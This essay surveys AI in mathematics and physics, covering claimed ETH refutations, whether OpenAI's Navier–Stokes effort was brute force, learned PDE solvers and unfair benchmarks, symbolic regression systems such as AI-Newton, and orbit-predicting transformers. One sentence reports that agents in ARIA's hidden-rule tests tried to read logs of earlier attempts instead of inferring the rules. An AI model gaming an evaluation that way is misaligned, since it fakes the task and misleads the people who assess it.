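Hundreds of papers assume ETH to prove that some problem is hard. One such problem is finding a clique, a group in a network whose members are all connected to one another. Trying every group of *k* members among *n* takes about *n*ᵏ steps, and ETH implies that no method does much better. If ETH is false, this may still be true, but the proof no longer works. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

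The refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, because the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. It also doesn't directly break encryption or help with every problem in NP, even though all of those problems can be translated into 3-SAT. In a natural translation of the round-trip problem, each variable says whether a given city comes at a given position, so 100 cities need 10,000 variables. An algorithm that takes somewhat fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is no use when the best direct method takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰. Computational Complexity makes the same point about this problem and about Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

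The refutation also implies that Levin's search has been able to find solutions to large enough 3-SAT problems in less than exponential time since 1973, because its list of programs already included a fast enough one. Nobody could prove this before the refutation, and the constant factor makes the search useless in practice.

In November, the same companies claimed to have shown that certain shortcuts do not exist. One of these results concerns the determinant and the permanent of an *n* by *n* matrix, which add up the same *n*! products of entries and differ only in the signs. A 20 by 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but a standard shortcut computes the determinant in several thousand operations. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each claim to have proved that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number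 of additions and multiplications. This is Valiant's conjecture, which computer scientists have regarded since the 1970s as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ.

The other claim concerns matrix multiplication. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two *n* by *n* matrices, and applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix takes about *n*²·⁷⁹. OpenAI says the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than separating P from NP. Both claims were about a day old when he wrote, so they need the same scrutiny as the ETH result. If they hold up, they also illustrate a limit of systems like AlphaEvolve. A scorer can compare the speed of two algorithms, but a lower bound must hold for every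 possible algorithm, including those nobody has proposed.

### Was the Navier–Stokes proof brute force?

The Week's *Proof* quotes Sophia Chen as writing in *Wired* that OpenAI "approached the proof with brute force". The effort was large, but how much could sheer numbers have contributed?

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, enough for 1.3 million attempts if a complete attempt at a long proof takes 100,000 tokens. Choosing the best of 1.3 million attempts supplies about 20 bits of information, because each bit halves the possibilities and 2²⁰ is about a million. Doubling the number of attempts adds only one bit, so spending all 300 billion tokens of OpenAI's September effort on Navier–Stokes would have added just over one bit.

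Twenty bits can account for only a few of the choices in a proof. Suppose, conservatively, that the 166-page manuscript depends on 100 decisions with ten plausible options each, and that everything else is routine. Those decisions allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and 1.3 million random attempts would cover about six of the 100 decisions. For one attempt in 1.3 million to succeed, the agents would have to make the right choice about 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On these assumptions, nearly all the information came from what the model had learned and from the papers it could read, including the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

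This calculation treats each attempt as a whole, but the agents did not work that way. Checking intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. If each wheel of the bicycle lock clicked at the right digit, a thief would need at most 30 tries instead of 1,000. Similarly, if a program could check each of the 100 decisions before making the next, it could find the proof in at most 1,000 tries instead of 10¹⁰⁰, even if it had no preferences. Each check adds about 3.3 bits, for a total of about 330 over the whole proof.

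The agents could test calculations by running code, and they could find mistakes in one another's arguments. But these checks mostly show whether a step is correct, and a correct step may lead nowhere, as many of NanoProof's did. No verifier can tell whether a lemma about a swirling fluid will be useful 50 pages later. The agents had to judge that for themselves, and the researchers helped by passing on promising ideas. The effort was therefore an enormous guided search rather than brute force in the strict sense.

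Chen's broader complaint doesn't depend on the term. She contrasts the company's haste with mathematicians' deliberate methods, which other scientists can follow. Impagliazzo similarly told AFP that he would have preferred the refutation of ETH to come from a person who could explain their thinking. Even a very well-guided search can leave no useful explanation of why it took its route.

Intermediate checks also explain why systems such as Hilbert break a theorem into lemmas. With an effective branching factor of 1.5, finding a proof of 100 steps takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ tries. If the same proof consists of five lemmas of 20 steps, and Lean can check each one separately, finding it takes about 17,000 tries. This reduction depends on having the right five lemmas, which Lean can't supply.

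## Solving differential equations by computer

The Navier–Stokes equations are differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rate at which it changes. A simpler one describes a cup of coffee at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C. Suppose the coffee cools at a rate, per minute, of 10% of the difference between its temperature *T* and the room's:

dT/dt = −0.1 (T − 20), with T = 80 when t = 0.

The solution is a function, T = 20 + 60e^(−0.1t), which gives the temperature at every time *t*. After 10 minutes it is 42.1 °C. Since *T* depends only on time, this is an ordinary differential equation. If the temperature also varied from place to place in the cup, it would be described by a partial differential equation, as fluids are.

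People use the word "solving" for four different tasks.

| Task | Example | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a formula | T = 20 + 60e^(−0.1t) | Put the formula into the equation |
| Computing numbers | The coffee is at about 42 °C after 10 minutes | Measure how far the numbers violate the equation, or repeat with smaller steps |
| Computing numbers with very many variables | The value of a contract that depends on 100 prices | Simulate random prices and compare the results with the known payout |
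| Proving how solutions behave | The coffee never gets colder than the room | Run the proof through a proof checker |

A system can practise finding formulas, proofs and numerical solutions without human examples, because a program can check its answers. A formula or proof that passes its check is correct, but a numerical solution only gets a score, and one that scores well may still be some way from the true solution. Only measurements, not these checks, can show whether real coffee cools as the equation predicts.

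### Finding a formula

A program can differentiate any ordinary formula by following fixed rules. Integration, the reverse, is much harder, just as factorising 8,051 is harder than multiplying 83 by 97. For some functions, such as e^(x²), no formula made from the usual functions gives the integral.

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used the easy direction to make training data for the hard one. Their program wrote a random function, differentiated it, and stored the derivative as a question with the original function as its answer. They made differential equations in a similar way. For example, the program might start with the solution y = x log(c/x), where *c* is any constant. Solving for *c* gives c = x e^(y/x). Since *c* stays the same as *x* changes, the derivative of the right-hand side must be zero, and this condition simplifies to

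xy′ − y + x = 0.

The equation is used as the question and y = x log(c/x) as the answer. Lample and Charton produced 40 million first-order equations like this one and 40 million second-order equations, which also involve the rate of change of y′.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to translate questions into answers. It produced up to 50 candidate answers for each problem, and the problem counted as solved if ordinary algebra software found any of them correct. On test sets of 500 problems, the network did better than Mathematica, a leading commercial algebra program.

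| | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 30-second limit | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Network, 1 candidate | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Network, 50 candidates | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the result impressive but the claim overstated. Davis (2019) points out in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* that the derivative of a random function is usually much longer than the function itself. The integrals in the test were therefore long expressions with short answers, an unusual kind of problem. Lample and Charton's own results support him. They also made forward problems by giving random functions to existing integration software. A network trained only on backward problems solved 27.5% of the forward ones, and one trained only on forward problems solved 17.2% of the backward ones.

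Mathematica also searched a larger space of possible answers. It can give answers in special functions, such as the Bessel functions common in physics, while the network used only elementary functions. Every test problem had an elementary answer, but most complicated integrals do not. The network produces an answer anyway, so a user has to check whether it is correct.

A formula that passes that check is right, but the software may fail to confirm some correct ones, because no program can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal. Davis gives the example of integrating sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)), an expression that looks difficult but always equals 1. If the network answered *x*, the software would have to determine that this expression equals 1, the derivative of *x*.

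Later work suggests that the comparison with Mathematica depends even more on the choice of problems. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) combined eight networks and solved 99.79% of its test integrals. Mathematica solved 98.30% on the same test, compared with 84.0% on Lample and Charton's. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, cite an analysis in which up to 74% of Lample and Charton's test expressions differed from a training example only in a constant or a sign. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) raises the same concern and proposes a new way to generate problems.

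Most researchers now use learning to guide conventional algebra software instead of replacing it, because users of that software want guaranteed answers. According to Shafiq and colleagues, the program Maple tries its 12 integration methods in a fixed order until one works. Barket and colleagues trained networks to choose the method instead. Sharma and colleagues trained a network on two million examples to suggest the next rule in a step-by-step integration, which reduced the number of steps sixfold. If the network suggests a rule that doesn't apply, the software rejects it, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. AlphaProof also uses this kind of guided search.

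### Computing numbers on a grid

Many equations in science and engineering have no known formula for their solution, so computers approximate the solution in small steps. With one-minute steps, the coffee loses 10% of its remaining excess heat at each step. After ten steps, the coffee is 60 × 0.9¹⁰ = 20.9 degrees above room temperature, or 40.9 °C. Steps of a tenth of a minute over the same ten minutes give 42.0 °C, much closer to the true 42.1 °C.

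If the temperature also varies in space, the program needs a grid of points. With 100 points in each direction, a line has 100 points, a square 10,000 and a cube a million. Halving the spacing in a cube multiplies the number of points by eight, and many methods then need time steps half as long, so the amount of computation grows sixteenfold. In *d* dimensions the grid has 100ᵈ points, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

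A physics-informed neural network does without a grid. It takes a time and a place and returns the value of the solution there, and training adjusts it until it satisfies the equation. For the coffee, if the network returns N(t), training could reduce

the average of (N′(t) + 0.1(N(t) − 20))² over many sampled times, plus (N(0) − 80)².

The first part is zero if the network's output follows the law of cooling at those times, and the second is zero if its starting temperature for the coffee is 80 °C. A network that always returned 20 would make the first part zero, but the second would be 3,600. This training needs no solved examples, so it is similar to self-play.

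These networks don't work very well for ordinary simulation. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports that they are known to be orders of magnitude slower than standard methods, and that training often fails to reach a reasonable approximation even on simple problems.

Neural operators learn to solve a family of problems instead of one. One might take, for example, a map of how easily water passes through a piece of ground and return a map of the water pressure. In a Fourier neural operator, each layer breaks its input into waves of different lengths, keeps only the longer ones, mixes them using learned numbers, and adds them back together. This carries information across the whole map with little computation. Many versions also have a second part that handles local detail. Once trained, the network gives an answer in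 a single pass, but it usually learns from thousands of solutions computed by a conventional solver that people designed.

#### Unfair races

Scientists have reported enormous speedups from learned solvers. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on fluids and related problems, leaving out physics-informed networks because their slowness was already well known. In 76 of the articles, the authors claimed to outperform a standard method. McGreivy and Hakim tested these claims against two rules:

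- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver may take an hour to reach an error of 0.01%, and a network a second to reach 5%. But the standard solver might also reach 5% in a second on a coarser grid.
- Compare with an efficient standard method for the problem, since a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair ones tended to report smaller improvements.

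McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with better standard methods, which beat the learned solver in seven cases. The most cited article reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times over a method on a 64 by 64 grid. A different standard method needed only a 7 by 7 grid and ran at least a hundred times faster than the original one, which reduced the learned solver's advantage to about tenfold at most. The ten comparisons came mainly from highly cited articles about simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where standard methods are strong, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The review is better evidence of how researchers make comparisons than of what learned solvers can do.

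#### When learned solvers pay off

Learned solvers have proved useful but limited in more careful comparisons since then. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, tested Fourier neural operators on water flowing through the ground, a two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow and the air pressure on vehicles. They ignored the computation needed for training, which favours the networks. On all three problems, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy and the standard solvers were faster at high accuracy.

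The speedups had different causes. In the fluid problem, one pass of the network replaced many small time steps, although errors built up when the network predicted far ahead. For vehicles, the network predicted the pressure on the surface without computing the flow through all the surrounding air. In the groundwater problem, the network did much more arithmetic than the standard solver. It was still slightly faster on an ordinary processor, and about ten times faster again on a graphics processor, which suits its type of calculation. The standard solver, however, ran on a single core of an ordinary processor.

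More training data helped less and less. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 groundwater examples cut the error from 0.92% to 0.49%, and a larger network reduced it only to 0.47%. At the rate Huang and Stuart measured, halving the error would take about ten times as much data. A standard solver, by contrast, can keep reducing its error by using a finer grid.

Training costs matter to anyone who doesn't already have a trained network. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, calculate how many problems a network must solve before it becomes the cheaper option:

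N* = B / (C_standard − C_network).

*B* is the time it takes to generate the training data and train the network. The other two terms are the times the standard solver and the network take per problem, at equal accuracy. If *B* is 100,000 seconds and the network saves 0.1 seconds per problem, it has to solve a million problems to make up for the time spent on training and data. If it saves 10 seconds per problem, 10,000 problems are enough.

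On simple test equations, the networks needed hundreds of thousands of problems to break even. On flows around several obstacles, a few thousand were usually enough, because the standard solver was slow and its errors grew rapidly on coarser grids. The break-even number also fell as Zhang and colleagues added dimensions, simulated longer periods or made the flow more turbulent, but the networks' errors rose at the same time.

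Published results can also be hard to reproduce. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a retest of one learned solver that found errors 2 to 40 times larger than published on every non-trivial case. When all the computation it required was counted, the solver never produced a net saving.

A language model can also write a conventional solver, as in *PDE-SHARP* (2025). This avoids training a network on solved examples, but the language model may need many attempts and much debugging, which makes a fair comparison with neural solvers difficult.

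### A hundred variables

A grid with 100 points for each of 100 variables would have 10²⁰⁰ points. Even two points per variable would give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Equations with this many variables come up in finance, for example, where each variable may be the price of a different asset.

Random sampling can solve some differential equations with many variables without a grid or a neural network. Suppose 100 quantities start at 0 and each drifts at random, ending at a value with mean 0 and variance 1. A diffusion equation with 100 variables describes how the expected sum of the squares of their final values depends on where they start. When they all start at 0, the expected sum is 100. A single simulation is typically off by about 14, but the average of 10,000 simulations is typically off by only 0.14. Adding variables makes each simulation longer, but the number of simulations needed doesn't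 grow exponentially, as the number of grid points does.

It isn't enough when the solution affects its own rate of change. For example, a contract's payout might depend on 100 asset prices, and its issuer might be more likely to default when the contract is worth little. Calculating how the contract's value changes over time then requires the risk of default, which depends on that value.

Jiequn Han, Arnulf Jentzen and Weinan E (2018) solved problems of this kind approximately by training neural networks. Their method starts with a guess at today's value. At each time step, a small network estimates how much a change in each of the 100 prices would change the value. The program simulates random prices and uses these estimates to update the contract's value. At the end, the value should equal the contract's payout. Training adjusts the initial guess and the networks to reduce the average squared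 mismatch over many simulations, and the adjusted guess is the answer. On three test equations with 100 variables, the results differed by less than 1% from values computed by other methods.

The method relies on three assumptions. First, one can rewrite the equation in terms of random paths, which is true of many diffusion equations but not of differential equations in general. Second, a network of manageable size can represent the sensitivities. A function with unrelated values at all 2¹⁰⁰ corners of a 100-dimensional cube, for example, would be too complicated for any network that a computer could store. Third, training finds good settings for the network, which nobody can guarantee in general. Even when all three hold, the basic method gives the value for only one set of starting prices.

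### Whether a solution becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid's speed can become infinite, and simulation alone cannot settle it. For example, the equation y′ = y², with y = 1 at t = 0, has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. But a program that takes steps of 0.1 gets y = 6.1 at that time. Smaller steps give larger numbers, but never an infinite one.

In a second equation, y′ = y² − 0.000001y³, *y* grows at a rate within 1% of the first equation's until it reaches 10,000, so the two simulations look very similar up to that point. But the second solution levels off at a million. However large the numbers in a simulation get, the solution could still level off just beyond the point where the simulation stops.

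Mathematicians get around this by looking for the shape of the singularity instead of simulating the equation forward in time. In the first equation, let y = Y/(T − t), where *T* is the moment of the blow-up and *Y* is constant. The equation then becomes Y = Y², and the unknown is now a finite number, Y = 1.

An approximate answer can now lead to a proof. Suppose a computer has found that the equation Y² − Y = 0 has a solution at roughly *Y* = 1. The expression Y² − Y is −0.09 at *Y* = 0.9 and 0.11 at *Y* = 1.1, so it must equal zero somewhere in between. For a fluid, *Y* is a self-similar flow instead of a number, so the proof is much harder, but the principle is similar.

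The approach became prominent after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid without viscosity in a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves spinning in opposite directions. The simulation suggested a blow-up, and a computer-assisted proof that accounted for all the numerical errors followed. According to Quanta Magazine, similar techniques then became the main way to attack the Euler and Navier–Stokes problems.

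Some singularities are unstable and form only if the fluid starts in exactly the right way. In an ordinary simulation, the smallest rounding error will push the flow away from the singularity. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Google DeepMind and its university co-authors searched for such patterns with physics-informed networks. The networks represent the pattern itself, so the search doesn't have to keep an unstable flow on course over time. The team built known mathematical properties of the solutions into the networks and used a more precise training method than usual. They found new candidates in simpler equations related to those of Euler and Navier–Stokes, and computed some of them almost as accurately as the computer's arithmetic allows.

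These networks are slow, but speed matters less here than in engineering. An engineer may need thousands of solutions, while a mathematician needs one very accurate pattern as the basis for a proof and can spend days computing it. Tristan Buckmaster, a co-author, later followed the same general plan with Levent Alpöge in their unconfirmed proof for Navier–Stokes without an external force.

### Systems that may allow no shortcut

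The formula for the coffee's temperature is a shortcut, because it gives the temperature after a million minutes without computing it for any earlier minute. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist whose company makes Mathematica, argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility.

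Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each new row from the last. Some of these rules have shortcuts. In one, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. If the first row has a single black cell, then after 1,024 steps exactly two cells are black, 1,024 places to the left and right of the start. This has a short proof that doesn't require working through the rows. Wolfram claims that most rules with complicated behaviour have no comparable shortcut.

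He trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of one complicated automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the pattern well but got the complicated parts only roughly right. This is a useful illustration, but one network's failure is weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

Mathematicians have proved part of the idea. Suppose a program called Predict could always work out whether another program would end by printing 0 or 1, in far less time than it takes to run that program. One could then write a program that runs Predict on its own code and prints the opposite of the prediction. The prediction would be wrong, so Predict can't exist. Some very simple systems can imitate any computer program, and Matthew Cook proved that the automaton called rule 110 is one of them. So there is a limit to how much any method can speed up the prediction of rule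 110 if it must work for every starting row.

This proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical starting row or a particular fluid is hard to predict. Wolfram's wider claim rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which the same upper limit on sophistication applies to computations in nature, people and AI. This conjecture is hard to test because "sophistication" has no agreed exact meaning here.

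Critics also answer that science rarely needs every detail. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that grouping the cells of a complicated automaton into blocks can produce a simpler, predictable one, even in at least one case where the original can imitate any program. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets" of predictable behaviour, and he expects AI to help find some of them. He and his critics still disagree about how many of the questions people care about fall inside these pockets. Some clearly do, such as the pressure in a tyre, which can be calculated without following each molecule of air. Similarly, Huang and Stuart's network predicted the pressure on a vehicle without computing the flow around it.

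## Inferring physical laws from data

Scientists often have only measurements and must find the equation that describes them. Symbolic regression automates part of this work by searching for a short formula that fits the data. The computer searches for both the form of the formula and the numbers in it, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the form, such as y = ax + b, and the computer finds only *a* and *b*.

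### Counting formulas

Suppose a program has measurements of the gravitational force *F* between two bodies, their masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance *r* between them. To find a formula for *F*, it may add, subtract, multiply and divide the masses, the distance and the gravitational constant *G*. Newton's law, *F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ (*r* × *r*), takes four operations.

A formula with *k* operations contains *k* + 1 quantities. There are 4ᵏ ways to choose the operations and 4ᵏ⁺¹ ways to choose the quantities, and the brackets can also go in different places.

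| Operations | Ways to place the brackets | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 5 | 81,920 |
| 4 | 14 | 3,670,016 |

The total is 3,754,052, counting formulas such as m₁ × m₂ and m₂ × m₁ separately. A computer could try them all by brute force, but with ten operations there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ formulas.

Checking units rules out almost all of the formulas. Force is measured in kg·m/s², and *G* in m³/(kg·s²). *G* is the only input with seconds in its units, so the formula needs one *G*. It then needs two masses multiplied in to get the kilograms right, and two divisions by *r* to get the metres right. That uses up all five places, so of the 3.75 million formulas only three different ones have the right units: Gm₁²/r², Gm₁m₂/r² and Gm₂²/r². If the measured force also stays the same when the two bodies trade places, the formula must be Gm₁m₂/r².

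Some longer formulas, such as G(m₁ + m₂)²/r², pass both tests. Separability can rule this one out. A formula is separable if it is a product of one part that depends on m₁ and another that depends on m₂. Doubling m₁ then always changes the force by the same factor, which is 2 in Newton's law. In the other formula, doubling m₁ from 1 to 2 multiplies the force by 2.25 if m₂ is 1, but by 1.56 if m₂ is 3. Separability also lets a program search for each part separately. If a ten-operation formula is a product of parts with four and five operations, the program has about 180 million candidates to try instead of 7 × 10¹⁶.

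Most of the saving in this example came from the units, which people supplied. Physicists gave *G* its units to make Newton's law balance, so those units already reflected the square of the distance.

Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that symbolic regression, like the search for short proofs, has no method that is fast in every case unless P equals NP. Many researchers had already assumed this. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) offers a second proof, meant to cover more complicated expressions. A simple case shows why the problem is hard. Suppose addition is the only operation and there is one measurement, with inputs 6, 10 and 15 and output 31. Finding a formula then means finding inputs that add up to 31. With many inputs, this is a close relative of the Subset Sum problem. But the proofs concern the worst case, and many known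 laws of physics are short and have symmetries that a program can exploit.

### From BACON to AI Feynman

BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, searched with rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. These rules lead to Kepler's third law from a planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the length of its year, *P*. With both set to 1 for the Earth, they are 5.20 and 11.86 for Jupiter. Both rise, so BACON tries D/P, which falls from 1 to 0.44. Since *D* rises as D/P falls, it tries their product, D²/P, which rises to 2.28. Since D²/P rises as D/P falls, it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is 1.00 for both planets.

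In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson searched recordings of real pendulums for quantities that stay constant, such as energy. They used simulated evolution, changing formulas at random and keeping the better ones. They had to exclude expressions like sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 however the pendulum moves.

Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark's AI Physicist (2019) studied simulated worlds where different laws held in different regions. It learned a separate theory for each region, then looked for simpler theories that covered several. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark's AI Feynman (2020) combined symbolic regression with tests for units, symmetry and separability. It recovered all 100 test equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. In each case, people had already chosen the variables and knew that a formula connected them.

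### AI-Newton

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Peking University that also has to invent some of its variables. It receives data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. The data include the positions of the balls, the lengths of the springs and the time, with random errors added. They do not include mass, force or energy.

AI-Newton repeatedly picks an experiment and a few of its existing concepts. It favours experiments that have recently led to discoveries or that it has rarely tried, much as AlphaGo Zero's search chooses moves. It then looks for simple combinations of these concepts that are constant or equal to zero throughout the experiment. Algebra software removes any law that follows from simpler ones, and AI-Newton keeps useful quantities as concepts for later attempts.

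Velocity is easy to define as the change in position divided by the change in time. To define what physicists call gravitational mass, AI-Newton hangs each ball from the same spring and records how far the spring stretches. It can also define inertial mass by how quickly a ball on a spring oscillates. AI-Newton detects that the two masses always agree and keeps only one.

AI-Newton finds more general laws by repairing ones that fail. When balls collide elastically, their total kinetic energy, the sum of ½mv², stays the same. But a 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s has 9 joules of kinetic energy, and it has none at the instant a spring stops it. AI-Newton searches for a simple extra term that keeps the total constant. Here that term is ½kx², where *k* is the spring's stiffness and *x* is how far it is compressed. If *k* is 200 N/m, *x* is 0.3 m at that instant, and the term equals the missing 9 joules.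 Adding similar terms for gravity gives a law of energy conservation that covers all the experiments. AI-Newton also recovered Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and the conservation of momentum, though some of its formulas differ from the standard ones by a factor of 2. On average, a run of up to 1,200 attempts produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws.

Fang and colleagues call this discovery "without prior physical knowledge". This is fair in that nobody gave AI-Newton the concept of mass. But they did build in the idea that an object can have a fixed property, which can be measured in one experiment and reused in others. They also supplied the types of object, the operations of algebra and calculus, a way to compute gradients on sloping surfaces, and the idea that a law is something constant or zero. The data came from simulations that used Newton's equations and left out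 friction. People designed all the experiments, though the system did not depend on any particular one, since it still found the main laws when the team removed some at random.

### Successors in 2026

Later work moves from balls and springs to particle physics. *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (2026) introduces ALBERT, a system that proposes quantum field theories, which describe what particles exist and how they interact. Its network learns from scratch by reinforcement learning, without training on physics papers. The reward depends on how well a theory fits experimental data and whether it obeys principles that physicists expect of any such theory. This method is close to AlphaGo Zero's, but ALBERT starts with symbols designed for quantum field theory, so it doesn't have to invent that framework.

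Other systems use a language model to guide the search for a formula. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) shows that a formula can fit the data well without being the right law. On a set of physics problems, the best method scored 0.66 out of 1 for accurate predictions and did just as well outside the range of its training data. It scored only 0.03 for finding the exact formula, and no method scored above 0.05. Different formulas can give nearly the same numbers. For example, x − x³/6 differs from sin *x* by less than 0.001 for *x* between 0 and 0.5.

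Language models are trained on text about most known laws, so a model that rediscovers one may only be reproducing that text. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore includes altered worlds as well as the real one. The British research agency ARIA (2026) tests agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) reports new results on water waves.

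### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Many researchers now use large neural networks that make predictions without producing a formula. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), a review of AI in physics, argues that researchers who make this shift often give up simpler solutions and deeper understanding. But a network might have learned the underlying law without producing a formula for it.

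Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions that followed Newton's laws. The transformer learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even for new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average).

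Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. For our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the test with thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described the network's predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance.

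For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to recover the law, but the network did not use it. The strange formulas are weaker evidence, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no law. They show that the forces the network predicted did not follow Newton's law, but not that it had learned five other laws.

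Three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave mostly poor results in a small test. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt did not identify these numbers as forces. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the difficulty was recognising where it applied. Newer models might do better.

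Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. Networks trained only to predict legal next moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct one.

#### A reply

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to choices in the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated words, so it had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute gravity. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

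The network then predicted orbits well, but it still didn't use forces. When it could see the last 100 positions, its internal numbers closely matched the dimensions of the ellipse along which the planet moved (R² of about 0.998) and matched the force less well (about 0.9). This is Kepler's description of an orbit. When the network could see only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the match with the force rose to 0.999. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough, because for a short time step Δt

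next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. But the network given 100 positions made better predictions, because averaging over many points reduces the effect of noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's approach over Newton's.

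This answers only part of the original criticism. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law. They also gave all their suns the same mass, while the masses in the original study varied. Two positions don't reveal the sun's mass, so the same network would need at least a third to handle the original problem. The original study aimed to test whether a network could use forces in a new task, but Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network instead. They acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for.

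Building in more physics also helps. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion. Adding data or enlarging the model is less reliable. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system and found their abilities "highly conditional". Larger models and more varied data improved some results but did not consistently help in unfamiliar conditions.

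### How little data could be enough

The orbit network failed after seeing 10 million solar systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, claimed in his 2008 story "That Alien Message" that a superintelligence would need very little data. He wrote that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. In a 2023 reply, the blogger titotal argued that many different laws would fit such frames.

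Under one possible law, A, everything falls with the same constant acceleration, 9.81 m/s². Under another, Newton's law (B), gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the centre of the Earth. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records the apple at the start, after 1/30 of a second and after 2/30. Under both laws, the apple has fallen 5.5 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third. The difference between the laws in the third frame is about 0.02 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the camera would have to be about 40 million times sharper to detect this. General relativity changes the fall by only about one part in a billion, which the camera couldn't detect either.

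Three frames can't even test law A, because its starting height, starting speed and acceleration can be adjusted to fit any three heights.

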